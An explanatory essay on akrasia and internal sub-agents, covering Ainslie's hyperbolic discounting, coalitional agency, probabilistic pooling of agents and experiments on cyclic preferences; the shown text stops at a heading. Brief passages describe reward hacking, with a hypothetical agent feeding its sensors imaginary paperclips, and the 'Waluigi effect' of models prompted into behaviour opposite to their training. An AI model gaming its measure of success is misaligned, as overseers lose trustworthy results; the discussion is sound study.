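A review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* discusses a drinker, Cheever, who plans in the morning to be productive that evening but frustrates the plan in the afternoon. Suppose a drink at 4 pm is worth 60 to him when he has it, an evening's work at 8 pm is worth 100, and he can't have both. Let k be ¼ per hour, so a reward four hours away is worth half its full value.

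| Time | Value of the drink | Value of the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 am | 20 | 25 |
| Noon | 30 | 33.3 |
| 2 pm | 40 | 40 |
| 4 pm | 60 | 50 |

Cheever prefers the work until 2 pm and the drink after that, although he has learned nothing new about either.

This could not happen with exponential discounting. If every four hours of delay halved a reward's value, the drink would be worth 15 to him at 8 am and the work 12.5. He would prefer the drink all day and never make a plan that he later broke. A more patient exponential discounter would prefer the work all day. In *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, Ainslie (2003) notes that every discount curve except the exponential sometimes predicts reversals.

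Cheever's preferences change during the day, but they don't form a cycle at any moment. His problem is closer to that of the saver and the spender, since one self makes plans that another undoes. The blog post *Akrasia as a collective action problem* describes Maud in similar terms. At bedtime she sets the alarm for 6 am, and in the morning she keeps hitting snooze. The two Mauds don't have much sympathy for each other, though they need not be enemies.

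### Lapses as precedents

At 4 pm, Cheever prefers the drink to work if he thinks only about today. But suppose he believes that whichever he chooses today, he will choose every day this week. Tomorrow's drink is 24 hours away and worth 60/7, or about 8.6. Tomorrow's work is 28 hours away and worth 100/8, or 12.5. Work is also worth more on every later day, and with enough days at stake its total value is higher too.

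| Days at stake | Total value of drinking | Total value of working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today only | 60 | 50 |
| Five | 78.7 | 78.5 |
| Six | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| Seven | 82.3 | 84.2 |

Each afternoon's Cheever would most like to make an exception for himself while all the others keep to the rule. He holds back because tomorrow's Cheever would remember the exception, expect more exceptions, and so have less reason to hold out. The rule lasts as long as each Cheever believes that his own lapse would lead the others to lapse too.

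In *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, Ainslie describes the result as a self-enforcing contract that arises when people predict their own behaviour. He argues that it requires neither a separate faculty of will nor brain centres with incompatible goals. The parties to the contract are one man at different times. Unlike a resolute chooser, the man doesn't have to act against his preferences, because with a week at stake he prefers to work even at 4 pm.

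In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) calls this kind of self-control resolve. He distinguishes it from suppression, in which a person tries not to think about the drink. Suppression takes continual effort, but someone who sees today's choice as a test case may need very little.

Excuses can undermine the contract. If a friend has a birthday, Cheever may decide that his choice today doesn't predict what he will do on ordinary days, and then only today's values of 60 and 50 count. A rule with an obvious boundary, such as never drinking before dinner, leaves less room for such excuses than a rule against drinking too much.

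Expectations can also work against Cheever. If he is sure that he will drink tomorrow whatever he does now, he has no reason to hold out today, and by drinking he confirms his prediction. A second man with the same tastes and impatience, but more trust in himself, will work all week. Ainslie accepts that nobody can therefore infer a unique set of preferences from a person's incentives. That makes the theory harder to test, because both men's behaviour fits it.

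### Work, Anger and Sleep

Ainslie's bargainers take turns, but Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described parts of the mind that act at the same time. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* quotes a passage from Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) in which he gets sleepy while trying to concentrate on a problem. He imagines that a rival, Professor Challenger, is about to solve it first, and his anger keeps him working for a while, even though that kind of problem had never interested Challenger.

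Minsky explains that his agency for Work used Anger to stop Sleep. He says Work needed this trick because direct control would be too dangerous. If Work could simply switch off Sleep, we would soon wear out our bodies, and if it could switch on Anger, we would be fighting all the time. He suggests that evolution removed the direct connections, so the parts have to influence each other indirectly, through fantasies and bribes, for example. A person may promise himself free time once he finishes a project, but such bribes often fail because he doesn't keep his side of the bargain.

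On this view, some internal conflict protects the whole person. A merged agent would not need such tricks, but it would have no safeguard if it gave too much weight to work.

### Sotala's account of coherence

Sotala wants to explain how a mind of this kind functions as well as it does. He defines an agent as coherent, roughly, if it switches to a better way of achieving its goals once it becomes aware of one. Someone who does her chores in a slow order is coherent in this sense if she changes the order when a friend points this out. Because the definition is about how people respond to mistakes, a coherent person may still have gaps in her preferences or a cycle she hasn't noticed.

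People sometimes see a better strategy and still don't adopt it. Sotala explains this partly by drawing on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a set of parts. In his version, an ordinary planner looks for the best thing to do, but "protectors" can overrule it to prevent a repeat of something that once went badly wrong.

His example is Eric, who learned as a child that it was unsafe to disagree with people. One protector makes him say yes to every request. As an adult he takes on too much, so another protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. That doesn't always work, so a third protector makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises. Eventually people stop asking him for anything important. Each protector deals with a problem that the last one caused, and together they more or less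 work. But in a very stressful environment, or one that has changed since the protectors formed, they may trigger each other until the person can hardly plan.

Sotala thinks the parts can become better integrated when a person revisits the memory that gave rise to a protector. If Eric recalls how his parents punished him for disagreeing, and recognises that his colleagues won't, the protector can relax. One reader doubted that animals without language could reprocess their memories like this. Another replied that researchers first discovered memory reconsolidation, a process in which recalled memories become open to change, in rats. The idea that this process also explains what happens in therapy is still speculative.

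Habits are the other obstacle. Suppose a woman checks her phone whenever she is bored, but would like to let her mind wander instead. In the model of bids to the basal ganglia, the old habit submits a strong bid because it has often been rewarded. At first she may pick up the phone before she remembers her plan. With practice she notices the urge, and the parts of her mind that pursue longer-term goals can bid for the alternative. If letting her mind wander feels better, its bids grow stronger until it no longer needs their support. Vividly imagining a benefit can also help, because it brings in other subsystems that pursue that benefit.

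For Sotala, akrasia is a disagreement among sub-agents. The woman thinks she knows that she should put the phone away, but only some of her subsystems are convinced. The others doubt it because the phone has often entertained her and occasionally shows her a useful article, whereas the benefits of daydreaming are uncertain and come later. Stress makes her more likely to fall back on the old habit. She will change if her mind as a whole becomes confident enough in the new behaviour, no protector with a heavily weighted bid blocks it, and she has enough slack in her life to try it.

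Sotala's account risks making everyone coherent by definition. If we infer what the whole mind believes from what the person does, nobody can act against the mind's overall judgement. To avoid this, we need independent evidence of what a person's subsystems expect, such as whether the person changes their behaviour after trying an alternative for a week.

*Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (Sebo, 2014) gives a different reason to doubt that akrasia is irrational. Sebo argues that if a person has different beliefs and desires in different situations, she can rationally do what she thinks is best for "part of me" while acting against what she thinks is best for "me". For example, Maud may hit the snooze button even though she knows that getting up would be better for her on the whole.

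### Coalitional agency

In March 2025, Ngo proposed coalitional agency, a theory of agents in which lasting conflict among parts is central. He intends it to apply equally to a person's sub-agents, people, companies and countries.

He objected to a merged agent with a weighted sum of utilities partly because the parts could gain by lying. Adding up their utilities requires knowing them, and often the only way to find out is to ask. Suppose one part of a man wants to go to bed at 10 pm and another at midnight, and he takes the average of their requests. If both are honest, he goes to bed at 11. But the first part can get its way by asking for 8 pm, and the second can then get its way by asking for 4 am.

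Ngo therefore wants the parts to use an incentive-compatible procedure, where each part does best by following the rules honestly. In the best-known example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. The parts might instead vote, or each take charge of one type of decision. Ngo expects them to bargain over procedures more than over outcomes, because they can't foresee every decision they will face.

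Ngo also draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. Someone who "predicts" that she will be warm and notices that she is cold may put on a jumper. On this view, a goal is a prediction so rigid that it is easier to change the world than to give the prediction up. Ngo likes this way of unifying beliefs and goals, but thinks the theory lacks an account of how rival goals compete and cooperate inside one agent. He proposes treating each roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals as a sub-agent, so the number of sub-agents depends on how much consistency we demand.

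The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to give more weight to the more confident ones, which gives sub-agents a reason to misstate how confident they are. Ngo would use a prediction market instead. Suppose a share costs 50 cents and pays $1 if it rains. A sub-agent that thinks the chance of rain is 70% can expect to make 20 cents by buying one. Traders can also profit by removing contradictions. If shares in "rain" and "no rain" both cost 60 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.20 and pay out only $1.

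Markets are less suitable for choosing actions. A sub-agent that expects a complicated plan to happen can profit by predicting any one step, but one that wants the plan to happen has to coordinate all of them. Ngo therefore suggests an auction in which sub-agents bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward from it. A sub-agent that expects a reward of 8 has no reason to bid more than 8. If it exaggerates and wins with a bid of 12, it can expect to lose 4.

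A market could not settle bets about values, because no later event reveals which values were correct. For values, Ngo prefers random-ballot voting, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord had proposed for an imagined parliament of moral views. The rule picks each voter's favourite option with a probability equal to that voter's share of the votes. It avoids Arrow's theorem because it leaves the result partly to chance.

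The rule also gives voters a reason to agree on a compromise, though not necessarily to keep to it. Suppose two parts of a person have equal shares of the vote. One values a hike at 10, the beach at 7 and a day in bed at 0, and the other values them at 0, 7 and 10. If each votes for its favourite, each can expect 5. If both vote for the beach, each gets 7. But if one votes for its favourite while the other still votes for the beach, the one that broke the deal can expect ½ × 10 + ½ × 7 = 8.5. The parts therefore need some way to enforce the deal, perhaps through precedents like Cheever's. Ngo also acknowledges that bargaining rewards voters who start from extreme positions to win bigger concessions.

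| Task | Ngo's proposal | Already worked out | Still a sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forming beliefs | Prediction market | Garrabrant induction, a mathematical theory of reasoning modelled on a market | How to build it into active inference |
| Choosing actions | Auction | BRIA, a framework by Abram Demski and others in which sub-agents bid for control | Whether it fits the rest of the system |
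| Weighing values | Random ballot | The voting rule | How to discourage extreme demands |
| Choosing the procedures | Bargaining among sub-agents | Theories of bargaining over outcomes | Bargaining over ways of deciding |

Ngo's main hypothesis is that if agents with utility functions bargained in an ideal way over how to make decisions, they would often settle on a system much like this one. We could then describe the market's prices as the larger agent's beliefs and the results of the votes as its goals. As support, he cites Critch's work on parties who disagree about the facts, in which their shared agent shifts influence towards whoever predicts well, as a market does. That result does not cover auctions or voting, and nobody has proved the hypothesis. Ngo calls his own work vague and tentative.

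One reader thought the theory unnecessarily restricts what agents are like inside. An individual that isn't made of parts could still choose to listen to several others and do whatever their coalition would endorse. If so, any agent might adopt a policy of acting as a coalition, and observing that policy would not reveal how the agent was built.

### Agents made of agents

Ngo's search for a theory that works at every scale overlaps with that of Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit (2024) uses a conversation with the language model Claude to explain what such a theory should achieve. He is interested in systems where it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. A corporation is one example, because its employees have goals and we can predict much of what the corporation itself does by ascribing goals and strategies to it. In a shopping mall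 crowd, only the individual shoppers are worth treating as agents.

Kulveit lists three requirements for the theory. First, it must use the same type of mathematical object at every level. A theory in which agents vote to produce a contract fails this requirement, because a contract is not an agent. Second, it must be able to describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a whole that gains power at the expense of its parts. Third, its objects must represent something like beliefs and goals, including goals about other levels, as when a company wants more loyal staff.

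He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood part of it and few people expected mathematics to help. He would like a theory that could define what it means for a person to be kind to her own parts. Some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, whereas he tries to make sure his different desires can trust the whole. He offers no formal theory of his own, and none that he discusses meets all his requirements.

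A reader responded with a small model, which they called extremely simplistic. Two players each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. We can ascribe goals to a player if some set of beliefs and utilities would make the player's choice uniquely best. Tossing the coin can meet this test for each player separately, for example if the player fears that the opponent will match any definite choice. But if both toss coins, the four possible results are equally likely, and the average of their utilities can't be higher than the largest. Some pair of definite choices would therefore have been at least as good, whatever the players jointly wanted, so we can't ascribe a joint goal to them. We can ascribe one if each player makes a definite choice. The model gives a precise sense in which two agents may fail to form a third, joint agent, though it leaves out learning, bargaining and conflict between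 levels.

### When pooling can benefit every member

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) present a more developed theory in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They borrow from active inference and represent an agent by the probabilities it assigns to possible outcomes, with high probabilities for outcomes it favours. The agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of that probability. They chose the logarithm because developers train language models to assign high log-probabilities to their training text.

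Several agents can combine their probabilities by linear pooling, which takes a weighted average, or by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies them:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z.

The weights β add up to 1, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Either way, the combination is another set of probabilities, so it is the same type of agent as its members. This satisfies the first of Kulveit's requirements. A member benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled probabilities than under its own.

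Suppose two parts of a person both mostly want to spend the evening cooking, but one is also tempted by the pub and the other by the cinema.

| Source of the probabilities | Cooking | Pub | Cinema | Expected utility for each part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First part alone | 90% | 8% | 2% | −0.375 |
| Second part alone | 90% | 2% | 8% | −0.375 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.417 |
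| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% | −0.360 |

The first two rows give each part's own expected utility. Under the linear pool, each part's second choice becomes less likely and its least favourite outcome becomes more likely. The logarithmic pool does the same, but it also makes cooking more likely, because multiplying the parts' probabilities favours outcomes that both consider likely. Here, this is enough to leave both parts better off.

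Lee and colleagues prove that such mutual gains are possible with three or more outcomes, but never with only two. If the only options are cooking and the pub, for example, the pooled probability of cooking lies between the two parts' own probabilities. Pooling therefore lowers the probability of cooking for the part that gave it the higher figure, and that part gains only if its figure was below 50%. Pooling raises the probability for the other part, which gains only if its figure was above 50%. Both parts can't gain, because the higher figure would then be below the lower one.

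They also prove that, for any number of outcomes, linear pooling can never make some members better off without making others worse off. Linear pooling is like letting a randomly chosen member decide, and a member may lose a lot when the one chosen has very different preferences. The random ballot works in much the same way, which suggests that it is unlikely to benefit everyone unless the members first agree on compromises.

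Even with logarithmic pooling, some groups of agents are so incompatible that no choice of weights benefits them all. A part that benefits from joining a group may also contain smaller parts that lose by it. For instance, joining a company might serve a man's wish for a productive life well, but not the part of that wish that values a good night's sleep.

Another of their theorems shows that if an agent gives every outcome a nonzero probability, we can divide it into any number of distinct sub-agents whose logarithmic pool reproduces it exactly. So, as with Wentworth's veto committees, being able to describe an agent as a group doesn't show that it has real parts.

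Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which some users have found that training a language model to be helpful can make it easier to prompt into the opposite behaviour. In Lee and colleagues' model, if developers give more weight to a benevolent component but keep the system's overall behaviour close to what it was, some opposing component may have to gain weight to offset the change. They also calculate that bringing out the opposing component and then suppressing it can be more effective than only reinforcing the benevolent one. These results rest on approximations for small changes, and Lee and colleagues don't claim to have identified such components inside a particular model.

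The theory also makes it hard to separate what an agent expects from what it wants. That may be acceptable for a system that produces text by sampling from its own predictions, but it is awkward for people, who can expect to catch a cold without wanting one.

### Two conjectures about inconsistency

In 2026, a participant in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published two posts about why agents might have conflicting preferences, written under Ngo's mentorship. Both are openly speculative, and neither contains a formal model or an experiment.

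*Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* starts from the fact that an agent can check its success only through its own perceptions. A machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible might therefore connect its sensors to a simulator that shows it an endless stream of imaginary paperclips. AI researchers call this reward hacking: an agent satisfies its measure of success instead of the real goal.

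In the human example, Alice wants to be successful. Rejection by a prestigious university would make her feel like a failure, so she plans to apply only to a worse one that is certain to accept her. But she also wants her friend to think of her as successful, and the friend might consider this cowardly. She feels guilty and applies to the better university after all. The post suggests that Alice's two goals keep her from satisfying either one too easily. She might act on each some of the time, as a hedge against choosing the wrong one.

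A reader objected that people often do deceive themselves this way, and that when they don't, it is because they care about the real thing. The reply was that self-deception is the default, and that the puzzle is why people don't carry it to the point of killing themselves. Alice's case doesn't settle the matter. Two measures are harder to cheat than one only if the same trick doesn't work on both, and her second goal is also about appearances, so she could satisfy it by lying to her friend.

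The follow-up post describes preferences as competing for salience, or prominence in the agent's thinking. Bob, for example, sees himself as both a good family member and a vegan. He often thinks about being a vegan when he shops for food, but his wish for family harmony doesn't come to mind until he goes home. At Christmas his family serves him chicken, and he can't satisfy both preferences. The one he fails to satisfy will probably make him feel guilty and stay on his mind until he makes up for it. He may donate to an animal charity if he eats the chicken, or go out of his way to show his gratitude if he refuses it.

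The post interprets this guilt as a bid for power by the losing preference, and treats preferences that are often salient and carry a lot of weight as defining the agent. But guilt has simpler explanations. Bob may just regret having hurt his family, and a single set of values that included both animals and relatives could also lead him to make amends.

A reader added that the parts may not be evenly matched. The morning after a party, the part of a man that wants to be productive has a reason to weaken the part that wants to drink, perhaps by committing him to stay sober. The part that wants to drink cares little about the future, so it has less reason to resist. In theory, long-term motives should gradually win, but many people go on drinking for years. The reader suggested that the habit is hard to break and that partying can become part of how people see themselves.

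### Whether sub-agents explain anything

Some writers on self-control reject the idea of sub-agents. They argue that we can explain why a man surfs the internet when he means to work by assuming only that his brain can run several motor programs (patterns that control movement) at once and that these sometimes conflict. Giving each program its own goals adds nothing to the explanation. It may even make the problem worse, because a man who says that "another part" of him wants to surf the internet can feel superior to that part and avoid admitting that he wants to do it himself.

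A related complaint is that dividing a person into many little people doesn't explain how a person works, because the little people would need explaining too. Even when therapy with "parts" is effective, that doesn't show that the mind is made of them. According to one critic, people can come to behave as if almost any model of the mind were true if they think and act on it long enough. A patient who finds distinct parts in herself after months of looking for them may have learned to produce them.

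Sotala can accept much of this. In his account, the sub-agent behind a phone habit is just a neural pattern that responds to boredom by generating an intention to look at the phone. He also allows that a protector might be a simple learner that acts to prevent some outcome and adjusts according to whether it succeeds. Neither is a little person, and both are simpler than the mind they help explain. Defenders of the therapeutic language say that people who have already disowned a desire may find it easier to acknowledge if they treat it with the sympathy they would show someone else.

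The neuroscientist Marc Lewis attributes the persistence of addiction to habit, but Ainslie (2016) argues in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit* that people also learn to interpret their current choices as test cases for how they will choose in future. A habit should grow only a little stronger with each repetition. But if a drinker is relying on precedent, a single lapse after a year of sobriety may do far more damage than that, because it changes what he expects of himself.

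We can use a similar test for sub-agents that exist side by side. Suppose the woman who wants to use her phone less leaves it in a drawer. If she only keeps reaching for her empty pocket, habit explains her behaviour well enough. If she also remembers an urgent reason to open her laptop, and then decides to visit a talkative colleague, something in her is finding new means to the same end. It is then useful to say that a part of her has the goal of escaping boredom, even if that part is only a set of neurons.

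## Evidence on whether people have cyclic preferences

If conflicting goals can give people cyclic preferences, people should sometimes choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Experimenters have observed such cycles since the 1950s. But mistakes and changes of mind can also produce these cycles in people whose preferences aren't cyclic. Most later research has tried to tell these causes apart.

### One answer to each question

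May had students choose between potential marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The design suits the idea of sub-agents, because a different sub-agent could plausibly care about each quality. But each student compared each pair only once, so a single mistake could make consistent preferences look cyclic.

Suppose a student ranks the partners A, B, C and gives the wrong answer to each question with probability e. Her answers form a circle if she slips only when comparing A with C, or if she slips on both of the other questions but not on that one. The chance of this is

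e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

If a student with consistent preferences among three options slips on 10% of her pairwise choices, her answers form a cycle 9% of the time. This rises to almost 19% if she slips 25% of the time, and to 25% if she answers by tossing a coin. So a group of consistent but hesitant students could produce quite a few cycles. To rule out slips as the explanation, an experimenter has to ask each person the same questions repeatedly.

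### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tested for intransitive preferences using five gambles. He thought that earlier experimenters, including May, had failed to find significant violations of transitivity partly because they had no theory for choosing which options to use.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
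| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He expected some people to use a threshold rule like Mr. S.'s, taking the larger prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they were far apart. To encourage this, he wrote the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in chance were hard to judge.

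Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and Tversky invited back the eight whose answers suggested such a rule. Over five weekly sessions, each compared every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. One participant chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but chose e over a in 85%.

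Because people's answers vary, Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. He then tested for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Six of the eight participants violated it, five of them significantly according to his test, and every violation was in the direction he had predicted.

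In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky told them that ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He then estimated how large a difference in ability each student ignored, and designed new applicants around that threshold for the 15 who seemed to have one. These 15 students' choices formed a cycle in 30.7% of the sets of three applicants. The threshold rule predicted 30.2%, and weak stochastic transitivity allowed for 19.9%.

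None of the 15 participants had noticed that their choices were circular, and a few firmly denied that they could be. When Tversky showed one student that his choices were circular, the student said he must have made a mistake, but he also thought the threshold rule was a reasonable way to choose.

Tversky selected people who were likely to produce cycles, so his results can't tell us how common cycles are. He wanted to know only whether he could produce them reliably. His explanation also doesn't require sub-agents that act separately. He suggested that people often compare options one respect at a time and then add up the advantages and disadvantages, so that they prefer x to y if

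φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) > 0.

Here uᵢ(x) is the value of x in respect i, and the function φᵢ determines how much a difference in that respect counts. Tversky proved that with three or more respects, this method guarantees transitive preferences only if each φᵢ multiplies the difference by a fixed number. With two respects, a person can give large differences extra weight and still have transitive preferences, as long as she does so in the same way for both.

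Suppose three jobs score (3, 1, 0), (0, 3, 2) and (2, 0, 4) for pay, rank and location. A woman compares two jobs by squaring the difference on each goal, then adding the squares that favor one job and subtracting those that favor the other. The first job beats the second by 9 − 4 − 4 = 1, the second beats the third by 9 − 4 − 4 = 1, and the third beats the first by 16 − 1 − 1 = 14. Her preferences form a cycle, even though she considers all three goals in every comparison.

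### Goals that take turns

The same pattern of answers could come from someone who never has cyclic preferences. Suppose a person has three goals, and each determines their answers a third of the time.

| Goal in control | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Second | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Third | C, A, B | A | C | C |

Suppose a person has a consistent ranking of A, B and C in each trial, but her ranking changes between trials. She could choose A over B in two thirds of trials, B over C in two thirds, and C over A in two thirds. Her majority choices would then form Condorcet's cycle and violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though none of her rankings was cyclic.

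Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an adviser who lets her student suggest two places to meet and always picks the nearer one. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, so her choices over a term look cyclic. But her preferences aren't cyclic, because on any given day she ranks the places by how near they are.

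Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test, the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

where P(A over B) is the proportion of trials in which the person chooses A over B. The inequality must hold whichever options we call A, B and C.

We can see why by scoring each comparison in a single ranking as 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. A consistent ranking that puts A over B and B over C also puts A over C, which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In any other consistent ranking, at least one of the first two comparisons fails, so the total is at most 1. Any mixture of consistent rankings therefore also gives at most 1.

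The woman whose goals take turns gets ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1, the most the inequality allows. Someone who always chose in a circle would get 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which is too high.

People whose majority choices look consistent can also violate the inequality. Suppose another adviser chooses A over B in 90% of cases, B over C in 90%, and A over C in 70%. He satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but his total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which exceeds the limit of 1. If he always chose the nearer option, he would choose A over C in at least 80% of cases.

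However, a person with cyclic preferences can pass the test if she makes enough mistakes. If she always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A but gives the wrong answer with probability e, her total is

2(1 − e) − e = 2 − 3e,

which is no more than 1 if e is at least ⅓. When e is exactly ⅓, she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in two thirds of trials each, just like the woman whose goals take turns. We could watch both of them for years and still not tell them apart by how often they choose each option.

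### Testing the triangle inequality

Regenwetter and colleagues applied their test to Tversky's data on gambles. Six of his eight participants had exceeded the limit, but chance could easily explain the excess for all but one of them. The participant who chose e over a in 85% of trials broke six of the 20 inequalities that apply to five gambles, none with a total above 1.15. With only 20 trials per pair, someone whose underlying choice probabilities satisfied every inequality could quite easily have produced such figures.

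Tversky's original claim was also weaker than it seemed. In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that he had used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of his participants significantly violated even weak stochastic transitivity. Few people noticed, and Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that still cited Tversky's experiment as proof that people violate transitivity or rational choice more generally.

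They also reanalysed 107 data sets, including May's, that pooled the answers of many people. Twelve exceeded the limit, and four of those did so significantly, about as many as one would expect by chance. The pooled data are less informative about individuals, because a group can stay within the limit even if many of its members have cyclic preferences.

Their own experiment used 18 students not selected for any tendency towards cycles. Each student compared every pair of gambles 20 times in each of three sets: Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, gambles with equal average winnings, and gambles for prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only one student significantly exceeded the limit, and did so in both sets with cash prizes.

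Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that people's preferences are generally transitive, but they accepted that a mixture of cyclic preferences might also explain the data. To check their test's sensitivity, they simulated answers from 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that broke the inequalities, and the test detected 76.6% of them. This suggests that the test can detect large violations, but not that it would detect a person who has cyclic preferences and often makes mistakes, since her choices may not break the inequalities at all.

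Studies that repeat Tversky's task have led to different conclusions. *Risky decision making*, published in 2016, found very few participants with truly cyclic preferences, if any, and pointed out that several recent studies had not reproduced Tversky's pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many people violated weak stochastic transitivity in ways that a simplified version of Tversky's model could predict. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since a person whose goals take turns can violate weak stochastic transitivity without having a cycle. (Tversky's gambles are still in use, and Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave them to language models.)

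### Asking all three questions twice

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, questioned Regenwetter and colleagues' assumption that a person draws a new ranking at random for every choice. They had put other gambles between similar choices to make this more plausible. But if one goal determines a person's choices for an hour or a day, choices made close together will tend to come from the same ranking.

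This would be useful for finding sub-agents. If the woman whose goals take turns answers all three questions while one goal is in control, her answers never form a circle. A person with a real cycle who makes mistakes a third of the time will give circular answers in

(⅔)³ + (⅓)³ = ⅓

of such sets. So the two people can be told apart by looking at their answers together, even though they choose each option equally often. Spreading the questions out hides the difference.

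Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, used this kind of information. David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had given 100 people 11 sets of three gambles and asked for every choice twice. In one set, each gamble had three equally likely prizes, in pounds:

X = (15, 15, 3), Y = (10, 10, 10), Z = (27, 5, 5).

One study was designed to test the theory that people choose whichever gamble is more likely to pay more. Gamble X pays more than gamble Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than gamble Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Anyone who followed this rule would therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

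Birnbaum assumed that each person's preferences were the same both times, though they could differ between people, and that people sometimes answered against their preferences by mistake. If someone makes a mistake on a question with probability e, their two answers to it will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so e can be estimated from how many people changed their answers. People without cyclic preferences will sometimes give cyclic answers by mistake, but they will rarely give the same cyclic answers twice.

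In the set above, 26 of the 100 people gave the same circular answers both times. Birnbaum estimated that people made mistakes on the three questions 26%, 10% and 12% of the time. At those rates, only about four people would have given this cycle twice by mistake, even if everyone had held the consistent ranking most likely to produce it. But these 26 people preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, which is the reverse of the cycle the theory predicted. Nobody gave the predicted cycle twice.

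He found convincing evidence of this reverse cycle in three of the 11 sets, where he estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of people had it. The average over all 11 sets was 18%. The 51% estimate, from the set above, is the least secure because his model fitted that set poorly. The model fitted the other two sets much better, so it is hard to explain all the cycles as mistakes. However, the participants ranked each set of gambles between the two rounds, which may have changed some of their preferences.

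Birnbaum also showed why neither older test is reliable for groups. If a third of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a third have the reverse cycle, and a third rank A first, B second and C third, then two thirds of the group choose A over B, B over C and A over C. The group passes both tests, although two thirds of its members have cyclic preferences.

His method gives better evidence of real cycles than the triangle inequality does, but no better evidence of what causes them. A cycle might come from three sub-agents that vote, or from one habit of comparing gambles in a particular way. The method can also miss sub-agents taking turns between the two rounds, because it would treat a change of ranking as a mistake.

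### How quickly people choose

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, also used response times. People usually choose faster and make fewer mistakes when they strongly prefer one option, so if mistakes caused most cycles, at least one choice in each cycle should usually be slow.

One paper reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people chose repeatedly between gambles. It looked for cycles in people's majority choices, and counted a choice as fast if the person's average time for it was below their own median.

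| | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible circles | 95 | 306 |
| Average number per person | 19.5 | 47.2 |
| Share made up entirely of fast choices | 54% | 90% |

Fast choices alone don't rule out the possibility that different goals guide a person's choices at different times, because the person might choose quickly under each goal. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues therefore developed a stricter method that combines how often people choose an option with how long they take. They say it identifies cycles that neither random errors nor changes between consistent rankings can explain, and they found a substantial number of such cycles in both experiments.

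The example of the three goals suggests how response times can help. Suppose each goal gives 3 points to its favourite option, 2 to the next and 1 to the last. The two goals that favour A over B do so by one point each, while the third favours B by two. If larger differences lead to faster choices, the woman should choose B less often than A but more quickly. A person who really prefers A to B and occasionally makes a mistake should be quicker when choosing A. The exact scores don't matter. If we average each option's score over time, the differences

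(A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A)

add up to zero, so the three majority choices can't all be for the option with the higher average.

This argument assumes that fast choices indicate strong preferences. But a person might choose quickly because she is following an easy rule, such as taking the larger prize whenever the chances of winning look similar. Her preferences may still be cyclic, but her speed would reflect how easy the rule is to use rather than how much she cares about the result.

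The most common cycles in the two experiments closely resembled Mr. S.'s. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much larger prize. Tversky's participants traded in the opposite direction, but in both cases the small trade-offs didn't add up to the large one.

### Conflict between motives

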